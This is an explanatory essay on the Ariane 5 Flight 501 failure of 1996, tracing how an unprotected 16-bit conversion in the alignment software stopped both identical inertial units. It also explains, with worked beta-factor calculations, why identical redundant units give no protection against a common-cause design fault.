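# Ariane 5 Flight 501 and identical software in redundant inertial units

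## The rocket, its two inertial units and the purpose of a backup

Flight 501 was the first flight of Ariane 5, a heavy launcher that the European Space Agency (ESA) developed to succeed Ariane 4. The rocket left Kourou, in French Guiana, on the morning of 4 June 1996 and began to break up about 39 seconds after its main engine lit. The engines were working, but the device that measured the rocket's attitude and motion had stopped. An identical backup device on board had stopped a twentieth of a second earlier because of the same numerical error.

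### The launcher and its payload

ESA left the management of the Ariane 5 programme to CNES, the French space agency. Development took ten years and $7 billion, according to the New York Times Magazine's *Sometimes a Bug Is More Than a Nuisance* (1996), and produced a rocket that could lift two three-ton satellites at once. Much business depended on the rocket, since Arianespace, which sold the launches, held about half of a $3 billion world market, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ariane Explosion Blows Up More Than a New Rocket*. By its retirement in 2023, the rocket had suffered only two full failures, including Flight 501, according to ESA's *Portraits of Ariane 5*.

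Flight 501 carried the four satellites of ESA's Cluster mission, which were to study the magnetosphere, the region around the Earth where the planet's magnetic field dominates. When a single satellite records a sudden change there, scientists cannot tell whether the surroundings changed or the satellite flew into a different region. Credland and Schmidt explain in *The Resurrection of the Cluster Scientific Mission* that four identical satellites, spaced from a few hundred kilometres to a few Earth radii apart, can separate the two cases. The mission therefore needed all four. After the loss, the project team worked out that it could have one replacement ready in little more than a year, but the mission's scientists replied that a single satellite could in no way meet their objectives.

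Redundancy means having more units than the task needs, so that the system can lose one and still work. Cluster's four units were identical, but its task needed all four, so it had no redundancy.

Nobody had insured the satellites. Estimates of the loss differ, partly because they count different things. Flight International valued the four spacecraft at $400 million, while Aviation Week's *Ariane 5 Explosion Dooms Science Mission* gave $500 million for the Cluster project. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, put the loss at about 1.9 billion francs, or $370 million, plus a year's delay to the programme. ESA then paid for the mission again, at a reduced price of 214 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro). Two Russian Soyuz rockets launched the new satellites in 2000, and the last satellite re-entered the atmosphere on 1 September 2026, according to ESA's *Cluster's encore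 for reentry science a success* (2026).

### The inquiry board

Most of what the public knows about the failure comes from the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996). ESA and CNES set up the board within a week of the launch, under the applied mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. They promised it access to all the industrial teams and to any documents and hardware it needed (ESA, *Measures taken after 1st Ariane-5 test flight*, 1996). The board began work on 13 June and signed its report on 19 July 1996. The report traced the loss back from the explosion to a single arithmetic operation.

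The report's account of the facts deserves a lot of trust. The debris fell in mangrove swamp and savanna, but search teams found both inertial units, and the contents of their memories showed the precise circumstances in which they stopped. The board also examined the code, and simulations that ran the same software with the actual flight's trajectory reproduced the whole chain of events.

The board's account is not entirely an outsider's. The technical committee that assisted the board included engineers from ESA, CNES and the contractor Aerospatiale, all parties to the programme, and only a restricted group received a more detailed technical report. Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, accepted the board's account of events but rejected its diagnosis that errors in the specification and design of the software were to blame. He blamed the engineering of the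 computing system as a whole and held that the programmers had made no design error.

The board counted time from H0, the ignition of the main engine. ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996) puts booster ignition and lift-off 7.5 seconds later. Some retellings, including SIAM News' *Inquiry Board Traces Ariane 5 Failure to Overflow Error*, give some of the H0 figures as seconds after lift-off, which places those events several seconds too late.

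### What an inertial unit does

Ariane 5 steered by swivelling the nozzles of its two solid boosters and of its main engine, the Vulcain. The right swivel at any moment depends on which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving, and the inertial unit supplies those figures. (The board's report calls the unit the SRI, after its French name.)

An inertial unit uses only sensors inside the rocket and does not observe the ground or the stars. Its gyroscopes, which on Ariane 5 used laser light, measure how fast the rocket is turning about each of three axes. Its accelerometers measure the push along each axis. The sensors are fixed rigidly to the body of the rocket, an arrangement engineers call "strap-down", so their readings are relative to the rocket's own axes, which turn with it. The unit therefore has its own computer to convert the readings into angles and velocities relative to fixed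 directions.

At bottom the conversion is a running sum. For a single axis and a short time step Δt it looks like this:

new angle = old angle + (rate of turn × Δt)

new velocity = old velocity + (acceleration × Δt)

The real calculation runs in three dimensions and corrects for gravity, but it also calculates each value from the previous one, so small errors accumulate. If a gyroscope reads a hundredth of a degree per second too high, the calculated angle will be off by one degree after 100 seconds.

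The sum also needs a starting value. A part of the software called the alignment function provides it by levelling and orienting the unit before lift-off. While the rocket stands still at a known spot, the only steady pull on the accelerometers comes from gravity, which gives the vertical, and the only rotation is the Earth's, which gives north. A normal alignment took 45 minutes or more on the earlier Ariane rockets. The method does not work in flight, because the rocket's own movements swamp the faint signals it relies on. If a unit's computer stops in flight, it loses its running sum and has no practical way to begin a new one. Lions treats a unit in that state as useless for the rest of the flight.

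The angles and velocities travel over a data bus, a communication line shared by the on-board equipment, to the main computer (the OBC, in the board's report). The main computer runs the flight program and sends commands to the valves and hydraulic actuators that move the nozzles. The rocket turns, the sensors register the turn, and the cycle repeats. Without an inertial unit, this loop has no input. A launcher supported by its own thrust tends to tip and needs constant small corrections to stay upright. It also cannot withstand much tilt at speed. Flight 501 broke up once the angle between its long axis and the oncoming air passed 20 degrees. The board judged that the loss of the mission was inevitable once neither inertial unit was working.

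### Two units, one in reserve

Ariane 5 carried two inertial units, which ran in parallel with identical hardware and software. It also carried two main computers and duplicates of several other units in the flight control system. Sextant Avionique made the inertial units. Their design, especially the software, was practically the same as that of the units already in service on Ariane 4.

One of the two inertial units was active, and the main computer used its data to steer the rocket. The other was in hot standby: it ran the whole time, took its own measurements and kept its own running sum. A cold spare, which stays off until needed, would have been useless because it would have started in mid-flight with no initial value for that sum. If the main computer detected that the active unit had failed, it switched immediately to the other, provided that the other was working properly.

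In this report, a system has "failed" when it stops doing its job. Engineers distinguish such a failure from a fault, which is a defect. A cracked solder joint and a wrong line in a program are both faults, and either can lie dormant for years. Furniss, in Flight International, counted 57 successful Ariane 4 launches with this inertial unit. The fault that ended Flight 501 was in the same software throughout those launches, but it never produced a failure because no Ariane 4 flight created the conditions that would trigger it.

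Some faults appear when a program reaches an operation it cannot complete, such as a division by zero. The program then raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the normal run of instructions. Programmers can prepare for this by writing a handler, a few instructions that let the program continue, perhaps with a substitute value. Without a handler, the program stops. One common trigger is overflow, an attempt to store a number too large for the space reserved for it. A signed 16-bit whole number, for example, can take 2^16 = 65,536 different values, from −32,768 to 32,767, so 40,000 does not fit.

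The specification required the Ariane inertial unit to respond to any exception by signalling the failure on the data bus, saving the circumstances in non-volatile memory, and shutting down its processor. This makes sense if the exception comes from a broken part, which engineers call a random hardware failure. A computer with a broken part may produce any number, and the main computer gets a clear signal to switch to the working backup running alongside it.

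### Standby and voting

Other systems use voting to handle a faulty unit. Three or more units send their outputs to the main computer at the same time, and it compares them and follows the majority. If three inertial units gave the rocket's tilt as 4.0, 4.0 and 4.6 degrees, the main computer could discard the third figure without knowing what went wrong inside that unit. If there were only two units and they gave 4.0 and 4.6, the computer could detect the disagreement but could not tell from the numbers alone which was right.

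A standby pair overcomes this difficulty only when the fault is easy to detect. Outright breakdowns usually are, but the slow drift caused by a slightly inaccurate gyroscope is not. In *A new generation of IRS with innovative architecture based on HRG*, Negri, Labarre and colleagues (2016) describe this as a weakness of the duplicated inertial units that launchers traditionally carry, because a pair allows no majority vote and a gradual loss of accuracy in one unit can go undetected.

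The number of units a system needs therefore depends on how they fail. Suppose the system must survive f failures. If a failed unit always stops sending data, f + 1 units are enough, because any unit still sending data is a good one. If a failed unit may keep sending wrong figures, the good units must outnumber the faulty ones, which takes 2f + 1 units. Surviving one failure takes two units in the first case and three in the second. Surviving two failures takes three and five.

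By this count, the two units on Ariane 5 could tolerate one failure, provided the failed unit stopped transmitting. Le Lann objected that the engineers had relied on this condition without stating it, and had also assumed that at most one of the two computers would fail. The board had written of "considerable redundancy" in the flight control system, but Le Lann considered a plain pair of identical units the weakest type of redundancy imaginable. The US Space Shuttle, by comparison, had four computers and a fifth as a spare.

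This verdict seems a little harsh on the number of units. Every additional unit costs money and adds weight, which is tightly limited on a launcher. If the units reliably shut down when a part breaks, two are enough to cover one breakdown. Twenty years after Flight 501, Negri and colleagues still called duplication the classic approach. Their proposal avoids the weight of a third complete unit by putting six gyroscopes and six accelerometers into a single device and triplicating only the functions the sensors share.

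The unstated assumption about the number of failures is more serious. Both formulas take that number, f, as given and leave out why the units fail. A backup unit is useful only if f stays at one, meaning that whatever stops the active unit leaves the other running. The two units on Flight 501 had the same parts and ran the same program. They were also on the same rocket, measuring the same motion at the same time, so the same cause could stop both.

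## What failed on 4 June 1996, step by step

Each inertial unit on Flight 501 separately calculated a number that grew with the rocket's horizontal speed. About 37 seconds after the main engine lit, this number became too large for the space the programmers had reserved for it, which made each unit stop, first the backup and then the active one. The rocket broke up a little over two seconds later.

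### From ignition to break-up

The countdown went smoothly apart from a wait for better visibility, and the main engine lit at 09:33:59 local time (H0). After lift-off the rocket flew normally for almost half a minute. *Ariane-5*, a review of the flight by de Dalmau and Gigou that ESA published in February 1997, reports that the rocket was slightly slow. About 30 seconds into the flight, it was 100 metres below its planned altitude and flying at Mach 0.53 instead of 0.56. Both figures were within the specification, so an unusually powerful launch cannot explain what followed.

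One oddity in the telemetry was that, from H0 + 22 seconds, the hydraulic pressure in the devices that swivel the main engine's nozzle fluctuated about ten times a second. Lions concluded that this had no bearing on the loss, and de Dalmau and Gigou say the fluctuation was probably caused by air buffeting the rear of the rocket.

| Time from H0 | Time from lift-off | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −3 s | −10.5 s | Both inertial units enter flight mode; a 50-second timer for the alignment function starts |
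| +7.5 s | 0 s | The boosters ignite and the rocket lifts off |
| +36.7 s | 29.2 s | The backup unit stops |
| about +36.75 s | about 29.25 s | The active unit stops |
| +37 to +39 s | 29.5 to 31.5 s | The nozzles swivel to their limits and the rocket tilts sharply |
| about +39 s | about 31.5 s | The rocket breaks up and destroys itself |
| +47 s | 39.5 s | The alignment function would have switched off |

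Lions puts the gap between the backup unit's stop and the active unit's at about 0.05 seconds in one passage. In another, he writes that the backup had stopped during the previous "data cycle", and gives the period of a cycle as 72 milliseconds. The statements are compatible because 72 milliseconds is the length of a cycle. Le Lann mistook it for the gap between the stops. If one cycle runs from 0 to 72 milliseconds and the next from 72 to 144, for example, the backup could stop at 40 milliseconds and the active unit at 90, which would put the stops 50 milliseconds apart in neighbouring cycles. If the first stop is equally likely to come at any point in a cycle, a gap of 50 milliseconds will cross a boundary in 50/72 of cases, or about 69%.

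The Lions report does not explain why the units stopped at slightly different moments. Each unit measured the rocket's motion with its own sensors, so small differences in their readings or calculation timing were probably enough to account for the gap.

When the active unit reported a failure, the main computer could not switch to the backup because it had already stopped working. The active unit sent a diagnostic pattern over the data bus in place of some of the attitude data. Colin O'Halloran, the British member of the board, examined the unit's source code and machine code alongside the flight's telemetry. He recalled in Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020) that the diagnostic message included where in the program the error had occurred.

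The main computer treated this pattern as flight data. This was possible because a string of bits does not indicate what it represents. In an invented example, the sender uses the sixteen bits 0100000000000000 as an error code. A receiver programmed to read them as an angle, on a scale where 32,768 represents 180 degrees, would read the number 16,384 and calculate that the rocket had turned 90 degrees.

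On Flight 501 the main computer calculated a large deviation that had not occurred and ordered a large correction. The booster nozzles swivelled as far as they could go, and the main engine's nozzle followed slightly later. Because the computer was receiving no genuine measurements, the rocket's turn could not cancel the supposed error.

At 37 seconds the rocket was 3,500 metres up and travelling at 857 kilometres an hour, according to ESA. It tilted until the oncoming air struck it at more than 20 degrees to its long axis, and the load tore the boosters away from the main stage. The broken links between them triggered the self-destruct system, which worked as designed, about 4 kilometres up and about a kilometre from the launch pad.

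The misread diagnostic data determined how the rocket was lost, but the rocket would probably have been lost anyway. O'Halloran thought that without either inertial unit it would have been "essentially flying blind". Le Lann, who was much harsher on the design, counted the confusion of error messages with flight data as a separate fault that could destroy a later flight, but he agreed that removing it would not have saved this one.

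The rocket could send the circumstances of a failure to the ground only for whichever inertial unit failed first. For the active unit, which failed second, investigators relied on the memory recovered from the swamp.

### The number that did not fit

The number, called BH (horizontal bias) in the software, was an internal result of the alignment function. Lions describes it as an indicator of the precision of the alignment over time, related to the horizontal velocity that the unit senses.

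A rocket standing on its pad has no horizontal velocity, so if the unit calculates one, the cause must be an error. For example, a slightly tilted reference direction makes a little of gravity's pull look like sideways acceleration. A small BH on the pad therefore indicates a good alignment.

The same calculation is meaningless in flight, because the alignment function treats the launcher's real movements as sensor defects. BH then grows as the rocket gains horizontal speed and does not measure alignment. Le Lann wrote that BH went to the main computer and determined the nozzle commands. This is hard to reconcile with Lions's finding that the whole function served no purpose after liftoff.

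The unit first calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number. Like scientific notation, this format stores significant digits and an exponent, so in its usual version it can hold values above 10^300. The software then converted the result to a signed 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767.

The line of code that failed has become a standard exhibit in courses on software verification, and Miné (2012), in *Introduction*, reproduces it. The line does slightly more than convert. It first divides BH by a constant, the amount of BH that one step of the whole number represents:

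n = BH / s

Here s is the constant and n is the number that has to fit into 16 bits. The conversion fails if n rises above 32,767, so the largest permissible BH is 32,767 × s. If s were 0.01, for example, BH could go up to 327.67. The limit of 32,767 is therefore not itself a speed. The public report gives neither s nor the value that BH reached, so nobody can work out from it how fast the rocket was moving sideways when the overflow occurred.

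The processor registered an "operand error", which means that an operation received a value it could not accept. The program had no handler for this exception, so the processor shut down as specified. Both units had the same line of code and the same constant, and were measuring nearly the same motion.

The rocket's attitude and velocity data were correct at that moment. In each unit, the software needed for flight was working correctly until the alignment function, which ran on the same processor, halted it.

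### Why the alignment function was running in flight

A timer kept the alignment function running for 50 seconds after the inertial units entered flight mode. On Ariane 5 this mode began three seconds before H0, so the function was due to run until H0 + 47 seconds, about 40 seconds after lift-off. The overflow occurred at H0 + 36.7 seconds. Had BH stayed within its limit for about ten more seconds, the function would have ended without an overflow.

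The 50 seconds came from a requirement more than ten years old, written for earlier Ariane rockets to handle a countdown stopped in its last seconds. On Ariane 4, the inertial units entered flight mode nine seconds before ignition, and five seconds before ignition the launcher began operations that took several hours to reset. If the launch team stopped the countdown between those two points, they could in principle restart it quickly, unless the units needed a new alignment. That would take 45 minutes or more, and a short launch window might close in the meantime.

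The engineers solved this by letting the alignment function continue after the start of flight mode, so that the units would still be aligned if the countdown stopped. They let it run for 50 seconds because the ground equipment needed that long to regain full control of the launcher. If the countdown did not stop, the rocket took off with the function still running. The feature served its purpose once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

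Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the function. Lions reports that it was kept "for commonality reasons", presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked well on Ariane 4 without a proven need. The French computer scientist Berry (1996) put the attitude more bluntly in *Logiciels*, a talk on software errors given four months after the accident, saying that one does not change software that works.

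The function became useless at lift-off on Ariane 4 as well, so the reason it kept running after that is less obvious. According to Berry, the designers thought it simpler and safer to let the code run than to stop it. He did not know where this judgement came from, but said it was not necessarily stupid. An instruction to stop could itself go wrong, and the running function did no harm on Ariane 4. Lions was more critical and questioned whether the function should have operated after lift-off on any rocket.

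The calculation of BH may have been out of date even before Ariane 5. *Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005) summarises details that the board's report left out and O'Halloran later published. The original Ariane 4 unit had mechanical gyroscopes. Its makers later replaced them with laser gyroscopes, which break down less often, and rewrote the quick realignment feature in the programming language Ada. They kept the old requirements, including the process that would later overflow. That process made little sense with laser gyroscopes, and the board's best guess was that it had been there for the mechanical ones.

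Ariane 5 took over the laser gyroscope unit from Ariane 4 with its software practically unchanged. Ladkin concluded that the accident was not a case of software reuse, because none of the old code survived the rewriting and the engineers had reused only an old requirement. This seems right about the earlier move from mechanical to laser gyroscopes, but it leaves out the reuse of the new code on Ariane 5.

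O'Halloran, quoted by Ladkin, says that when the engineers settled the requirements for the Ariane 5 unit, they may not have been able to tell that the new rocket would have no use for quick realignment, because the design decisions that made it unnecessary may have come later. That would excuse the original decision to keep the function, but not the failure to reconsider it in the years that followed.

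### Why Ariane 4 never reached the limit

An overflow could occur only if the alignment function was running while the rocket was moving fast enough horizontally. On every Ariane 4 that flew with this unit, the function ran for about 40 seconds, and the rocket never reached that horizontal speed before the function stopped.

Rockets take off vertically and then gradually tip over to gain the horizontal speed they need for orbit. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start than Ariane 4 and followed a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times faster. If BH rose in proportion to horizontal velocity, an Ariane 4 would have been at about a fifth of the limit at the point in the flight where Ariane 5 reached it, with only about ten seconds left before the function switched off. Lions says only that the two quantities were related, so the fifth is a rough estimate. But he is definite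 that BH could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of Ariane 4's trajectory, and that the margin was adequate.

The many successful Ariane 4 flights were much weaker evidence than they appeared, because each tested the conversion over roughly the same low range of values. Another fifty flights would not have tested the higher values that Ariane 5 was going to produce.

### Seven variables, four protected

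The programmers had analysed every operation in the software that could raise an exception, particularly conversions from floating-point to whole numbers, which can overflow. They identified seven variables that could cause an operand error, protected four of them, and left three unprotected, including BH.

A program can easily protect a conversion by comparing the value with the limits first and, if it is too large, using the largest number that fits. Each check takes a little processor time, however, and the project had set a target that the unit's computer should use no more than 80% of its capacity. Lions does not explain the figure. Le Lann, who asked where it came from, thought it was probably there to make sure that tasks finished on time, which would be a sensible precaution in a device that has to deliver results at fixed intervals.

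To keep within the target, the project partners looked for checks they could omit. They left the three remaining variables unchecked because they judged that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety, but this was wrong for BH on Ariane 5.

In *Put it in the contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) defended the programmers for leaving out the check. They argued that the analysis was correct for Ariane 4's trajectory, and that engineers who have proved a condition cannot occur are entitled not to check for it, because a program that checked for every possible and impossible event would never get any useful work done.

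The general point is good, but "proved" is too strong here. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. He also found that when the partners made the decision, they had not analysed or fully understood what values BH might take if the function ran after lift-off. BH did stay within its limit on Ariane 4, by an adequate margin, but that doesn't mean anyone had proved it would. A proof would have had to use Ariane 4's trajectory as a premise, and anyone who later proposed using the unit on another rocket would then have seen which premise to check.

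The source code contained no direct reference to a justification for leaving the three variables unprotected. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the decision, and the reasoning was somewhere in the project's very large body of documents. Lions concluded that this hid the assumption behind the decision from outside reviewers, though not deliberately.

O'Halloran's account in the 2020 interview was slightly different. He said the software's makers first wrote a guard against an oversized value, then removed it to reduce the load on the processor. The Lions report describes protection that the programmers added to four variables, but doesn't mention them removing any from BH. The report came out within weeks of the accident and draws on the documents and the code, so it is the safer guide to the order of events. The interview took place more than 23 years later, though O'Halloran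 had studied the code himself. In both accounts, BH was left unprotected to limit the load on the processor.

Berry found it odd that the project saved processor time by leaving checks out of a function the flight did not need, when it could have saved more by switching the function off.

### How the tests missed the fault

Engineers qualified the flight control system at four levels: individual equipment, software, assembly of the rocket's stages, and tests of the whole system. Each level was supposed to check what the previous one could not, so that together they would cover everything.

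The second level dealt with the main computer's software, and engineers did not study the inertial unit's software in the same detail. De Dalmau and Gigou explain that the programme had treated each piece of hardware, including any software inside it, as a single item. This embedded software appeared only in the functional specification that the hardware had to meet.

The project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory data out of that specification. Lions calls this omission even more important than the lack of trajectory data in the analysis of the variables, but does not explain why the partners agreed to it. The supplier rigorously tested the unit against its physical environment, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to require. But nobody tested whether the unit would behave correctly through the countdown and flight of an Ariane 5, because no such test was required.

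The rocket's designers did not give the unit's makers the new trajectory as a requirement. The designers also did not receive a list of the restrictions that followed from how the software was written, such as a maximum value for BH, because the specification did not include one. If it had, somebody could have compared the list with the trajectory.

A realistic ground test would have been possible, though not easy. No laboratory can reproduce the acceleration of a launch along all three axes for as long as a launch lasts. But engineers can put the unit on a turntable that reproduces the rocket's rotations and feed artificial signals into its electronics in place of the accelerometer readings. The Lions report states that such a test, either at the supplier or when the customer accepted the unit, would have exposed the failure.

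The other main chance came at the fourth level, in a simulation facility run by the contractor responsible for the launcher's overall design. Engineers there ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights, in which the main computer steered a simulated rocket and received sensor data from its simulated motion. The runs covered the planned trajectory, variations caused by the launcher or the atmosphere, and equipment failures and recovery from them. Many of the devices in the loop were real, but software models replaced the two inertial units.

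This had not been the original plan. When the project first decided how it would test, it recognised the importance of having the real units in the loop. It considered the turntable method, which was accurate but expensive, and a cheaper one in which artificial signals replaced the gyroscopes as well as the accelerometers. Either would have run the unit's complete software. The project chose the cheaper method, but reversed the decision in 1992, for four reasons:

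- The project considered the inertial units fully qualified at equipment level.
- The main computer's navigation depends critically on precise measurements, and the electronics that would generate the artificial signals could not achieve that precision.
- Engineers could simulate failures of the unit only with a model, and not with real equipment.
- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which would complicate the electronics between them and might reduce the precision further.

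The board judged these arguments technically valid but said they missed part of the purpose of a system test, which is to verify both that the parts connect and that the whole system works for its particular application. It saw a definite risk in assuming that equipment as critical as the inertial unit needed no further validation because it had passed its own tests or flown on Ariane 4. The board would have accepted less precision to have the real unit in the loop, since engineers could establish the precision of the guidance by analysis and computer simulation.

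The first of the four reasons is the weakest. The project left the real inertial units out of the system simulation because they had already passed their own tests, but those tests had not included the Ariane 5 trajectory. The simulation included the trajectory but not the units' software. Each level of testing relied on the other, so the software was not run with that trajectory until the launch.

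The third reason has a weakness too. A model can simulate failures that would be hard to produce in a real device, but only those that somebody has thought to include. According to ESA's summary of the inquiry, *Ariane 501* (1996), the simulations did not take the alignment function into account. The models could therefore run any number of flights without an overflow. Engineers ran some tests with a real inertial unit connected to the main computer, but as Lions understood it, these checked only the electrical connection and basic communication over the data bus.

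One run of the real software along the planned trajectory would very probably have exposed the overflow. It happened on an almost normal flight, 30 seconds after lift-off, and the same software failed in the same way when the investigators ran it with the recorded trajectory. Jézéquel and Meyer were reluctant to call this a testing error because no amount of testing can cover every case. That is true of most faults, but it is a weak excuse for one that did not depend on a rare combination of events.

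The last safeguard was the programme's reviews, which took place at every level and involved all the major partners and outside experts. They dealt with thousands of problems and potential failures, and Lions acknowledged that a design error of this type is not easy to find. But the reviewers did not fully analyse the limits of the inertial unit's software, and they did not realise that the tests would fail to expose those limits or see what might happen if the alignment function ran in flight. Lions counted the review process as a contributory factor in the failure.

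The board praised the completeness and traceability of the programme's documents, and Berry thought the software had been managed beyond reproach, so ordinary carelessness does not seem to have been the problem. Berry complained that this kind of management works through forms, which people can fill in without considering the content of what they record. A reviewer could confirm from the paperwork that the unit had passed its tests and that the partners had approved its unprotected variables, but to find the fault would have had to ask how large BH could become on Ariane 5.

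## Why a second copy protects against breakage but not against a design fault

The checks on the ground missed the overflow, so the backup inertial unit was the only protection left in flight. Such a backup can take over from a unit with a broken gyroscope or a cracked solder joint, but it could not protect against the overflow, which was caused by a design mistake that both units shared.

### Breakage and mistakes in the design

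A random hardware failure is the breakdown of one physical unit through wear, damage or a manufacturing flaw of its own. IEC (1997), a draft standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission for safety-related electronics, defines it as a failure that happens at a random time and results from a process that degrades the hardware. A unit's many components degrade at different speeds, so nobody can predict when a particular unit will break. Across a large number of units, though, breakdowns occur at a fairly predictable rate.

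A design fault is a mistake in the specification, the design or the code. Every unit of that design contains it from the start and can fail without any part breaking. The IEC calls the resulting failures "systematic". It notes that repairs usually do not remove the cause and that only a change to the design or the procedures behind it does. It also notes that engineers can deliberately trigger such a failure by simulating its cause.

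A brand-new inertial unit with the same program would also have shut down on Flight 501's trajectory. The investigators reproduced the failure by running the software with the recorded flight data.

Lions remarked that software does not fail in the way a mechanical system does, because it is "an expression of a highly detailed design". A bearing can seize under a load it carried the day before because the metal has worn, but a program does not wear. The line of code that stopped the inertial units had not changed since Ariane 4, and only the number it had to convert was larger.

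Design faults can occur in hardware as well as software. Le Lann imagined the conversion built into a special-purpose chip, with the same 16 bits for the result. The flight would have failed in the same way, and he thought the inquiry board would then have blamed a hardware design error. He concluded that the label "software error" was meaningless. The example does not fully justify that conclusion, but it shows that two identical chips would have been no safer than two identical programs.

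### The argument for a double failure

The reasoning that connects a design fault to the loss of both units has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The two units contain the same fault.
2. They receive nearly the same input.
3. They respond to that input in the same way.
4. Therefore, an event that stops one unit will also stop the other.

If a solder joint cracks in one unit, the other can keep working because it doesn't have the crack. A second copy protects only against faults like this, which the two units don't share.

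On Flight 501 the units did contain the same fault, since their hardware and software were identical.

The two units received slightly different inputs, because each had its own gyroscopes and accelerometers and no two sensors agree exactly. A rough calculation shows that this difference was far too small to keep one unit working. The overflow came about 29.2 seconds after lift-off, and the alignment function would have switched itself off at 39.5 seconds. If BH, the number that overflowed, grew in proportion to the time since lift-off, a gap of 0.05 seconds between the two overflows corresponds to a difference of about 0.2% between the units' values (0.05 / 29.2). To avoid the overflow, one unit's value would have had to stay below the limit for another ten seconds, which would have required it to be about 26% lower than the other's (1 − 29.2 / 39.5). If BH grew faster than in proportion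 to time, as it probably did on an accelerating rocket, the required difference would have been even greater.

A backup inertial unit can take over only if its measurements nearly match those of the active unit. If the sensors had disagreed widely, one of the units would have been useless for steering. Separate sensors therefore protect against a sensor that breaks, but sensors accurate enough for steering also give both programs the same dangerous value.

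The units also responded in the same way. The overflow depended only on whether BH had passed its limit, and the specification then required both processors to shut down. A second copy may survive a software fault that depends on details such as the exact timing of events, which can differ between the copies, but this fault did not depend on such details.

### Two failures a twentieth of a second apart

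The units did not stop at the same instant, but engineers do not require this for a common-cause failure, which is the failure of several redundant units from one shared cause. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines it as two or more items failing within a period short enough to put the mission in doubt. His example is a set of gas detectors in a damp room. The humidity makes all of them more likely to fail, but they may fail a long time apart.

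The period that matters depends on the system. For a launcher, it is the rest of the time the vehicle needs guidance, because an inertial unit that stops in flight cannot restart. A backup that stopped ten seconds before the active unit would have been as useless as one that stopped 0.05 seconds before it.

A gap between two failures can help if there is something useful to do in that time. The same draft standard, IEC (1997), gives the example elsewhere of a cooling fan that breaks and lets several computers overheat. They warm up at different speeds, so the second may fail tens of minutes after the first. If automatic tests detect the first failure, they can shut the plant down safely before the second. A rocket half a minute after lift-off has no such safe state. It cannot stop for repairs, and switching to the other unit does not help if that unit is about to fail too.

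The short gap between the two failures is good evidence of a shared cause. Suppose each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking during a 1,000-second flight, independently of the other and with equal likelihood at any moment. The chance that both break is 1 in 1,000,000. If both break, the chance that they do so within 0.05 seconds of each other is about 1 in 10,000. Two unconnected breakdowns so close together would therefore occur about once in ten billion flights.

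On Flight 501 the backup unit failed first, but this did not cause the active unit to fail. The backup was not steering the rocket, so its loss added no work for the active unit. In a cascading failure, by contrast, one unit fails and the extra load makes another fail.

Rausand divides a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the same thing happened to several items. For Flight 501 the root cause was an unprotected conversion that could not handle the values of the new trajectory. Rausand writes that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, including the same design, hardware, software, function, environment and location. The two inertial units shared all of these. Some were unavoidable because both units had to do the same job on the same rocket, but using identical software was a choice.

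### The arithmetic of a shared cause

The usual case for a backup rests on multiplication. If a unit fails on a given flight with probability p = 0.001, and the two units fail independently, then the probability that both fail is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. "Independently" means that the failure of one unit leaves the other's chance of failing unchanged. Without that condition, the correct rule is

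P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If one unit's failure makes the other's certain, the last term is 1 and the result is 0.001, so the second unit adds no protection.

Most real systems are somewhere in between, and the beta-factor model describes them with a single additional number. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, call it the most widely used model of common-cause failure. It divides the failures of a unit into two groups. A share β of them has a cause that strikes every unit at once, and the remaining share, 1 − β, affects one unit only. Two units can then be lost in two ways. Either a common cause strikes, with probability βp, or each unit fails separately, with probability (1 − β)p for each. Adding the two gives

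P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The sum is approximate because it ignores the tiny chance that both things happen on the same flight. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, it comes to

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 = 0.00010081

or about one flight in 9,900. A common cause for only a tenth of the failures makes the pair about a hundred times more likely to fail than the simple multiplication suggested. With β = 1, which is the case of a design fault in identical units, the second term disappears and the result is 0.001, the same as for a single unit.

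The calculation for three units is the same, except that the second term is cubed:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both of two units fail | All of three units fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If each unit fails with probability p = 0.001 and the failures are independent, adding a third unit makes the system a thousand times less likely to fail. If one failure in ten has a shared cause (β = 0.1), the third unit hardly helps, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from causes that would disable it too. Even when only about one failure in a thousand has a shared cause (β = 0.001), shared causes add as much risk to a two-unit system as independent failures do. The more reliable each unit is, the lower the β at which the two risks are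 equal.

The model assumes that a common cause always strikes every unit, so it cannot represent an event that destroys two units out of three. Rausand also points out that if engineers lower β, for instance by routing cables separately, but keep the total p the same, the formula counts the failures they have prevented as independent ones. Those failures no longer occur, so p should fall as well. Neither problem affects the comparison between β = 0.1 and β = 1 for a pair.

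A more serious difficulty is estimating β, because common-cause failures are rare and there are few data. The IEC draft derives β from a checklist of questions, such as whether the channels are on separate circuit boards and whether their designers worked without communicating. The resulting values range from 0.5% to 5% for computers and from 1% to 10% for sensors. Its drafters acknowledged that the scores rested on engineering judgement. Govardhan Rao and colleagues proposed a longer checklist with a ceiling of 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on how strong the industry's safety culture is.

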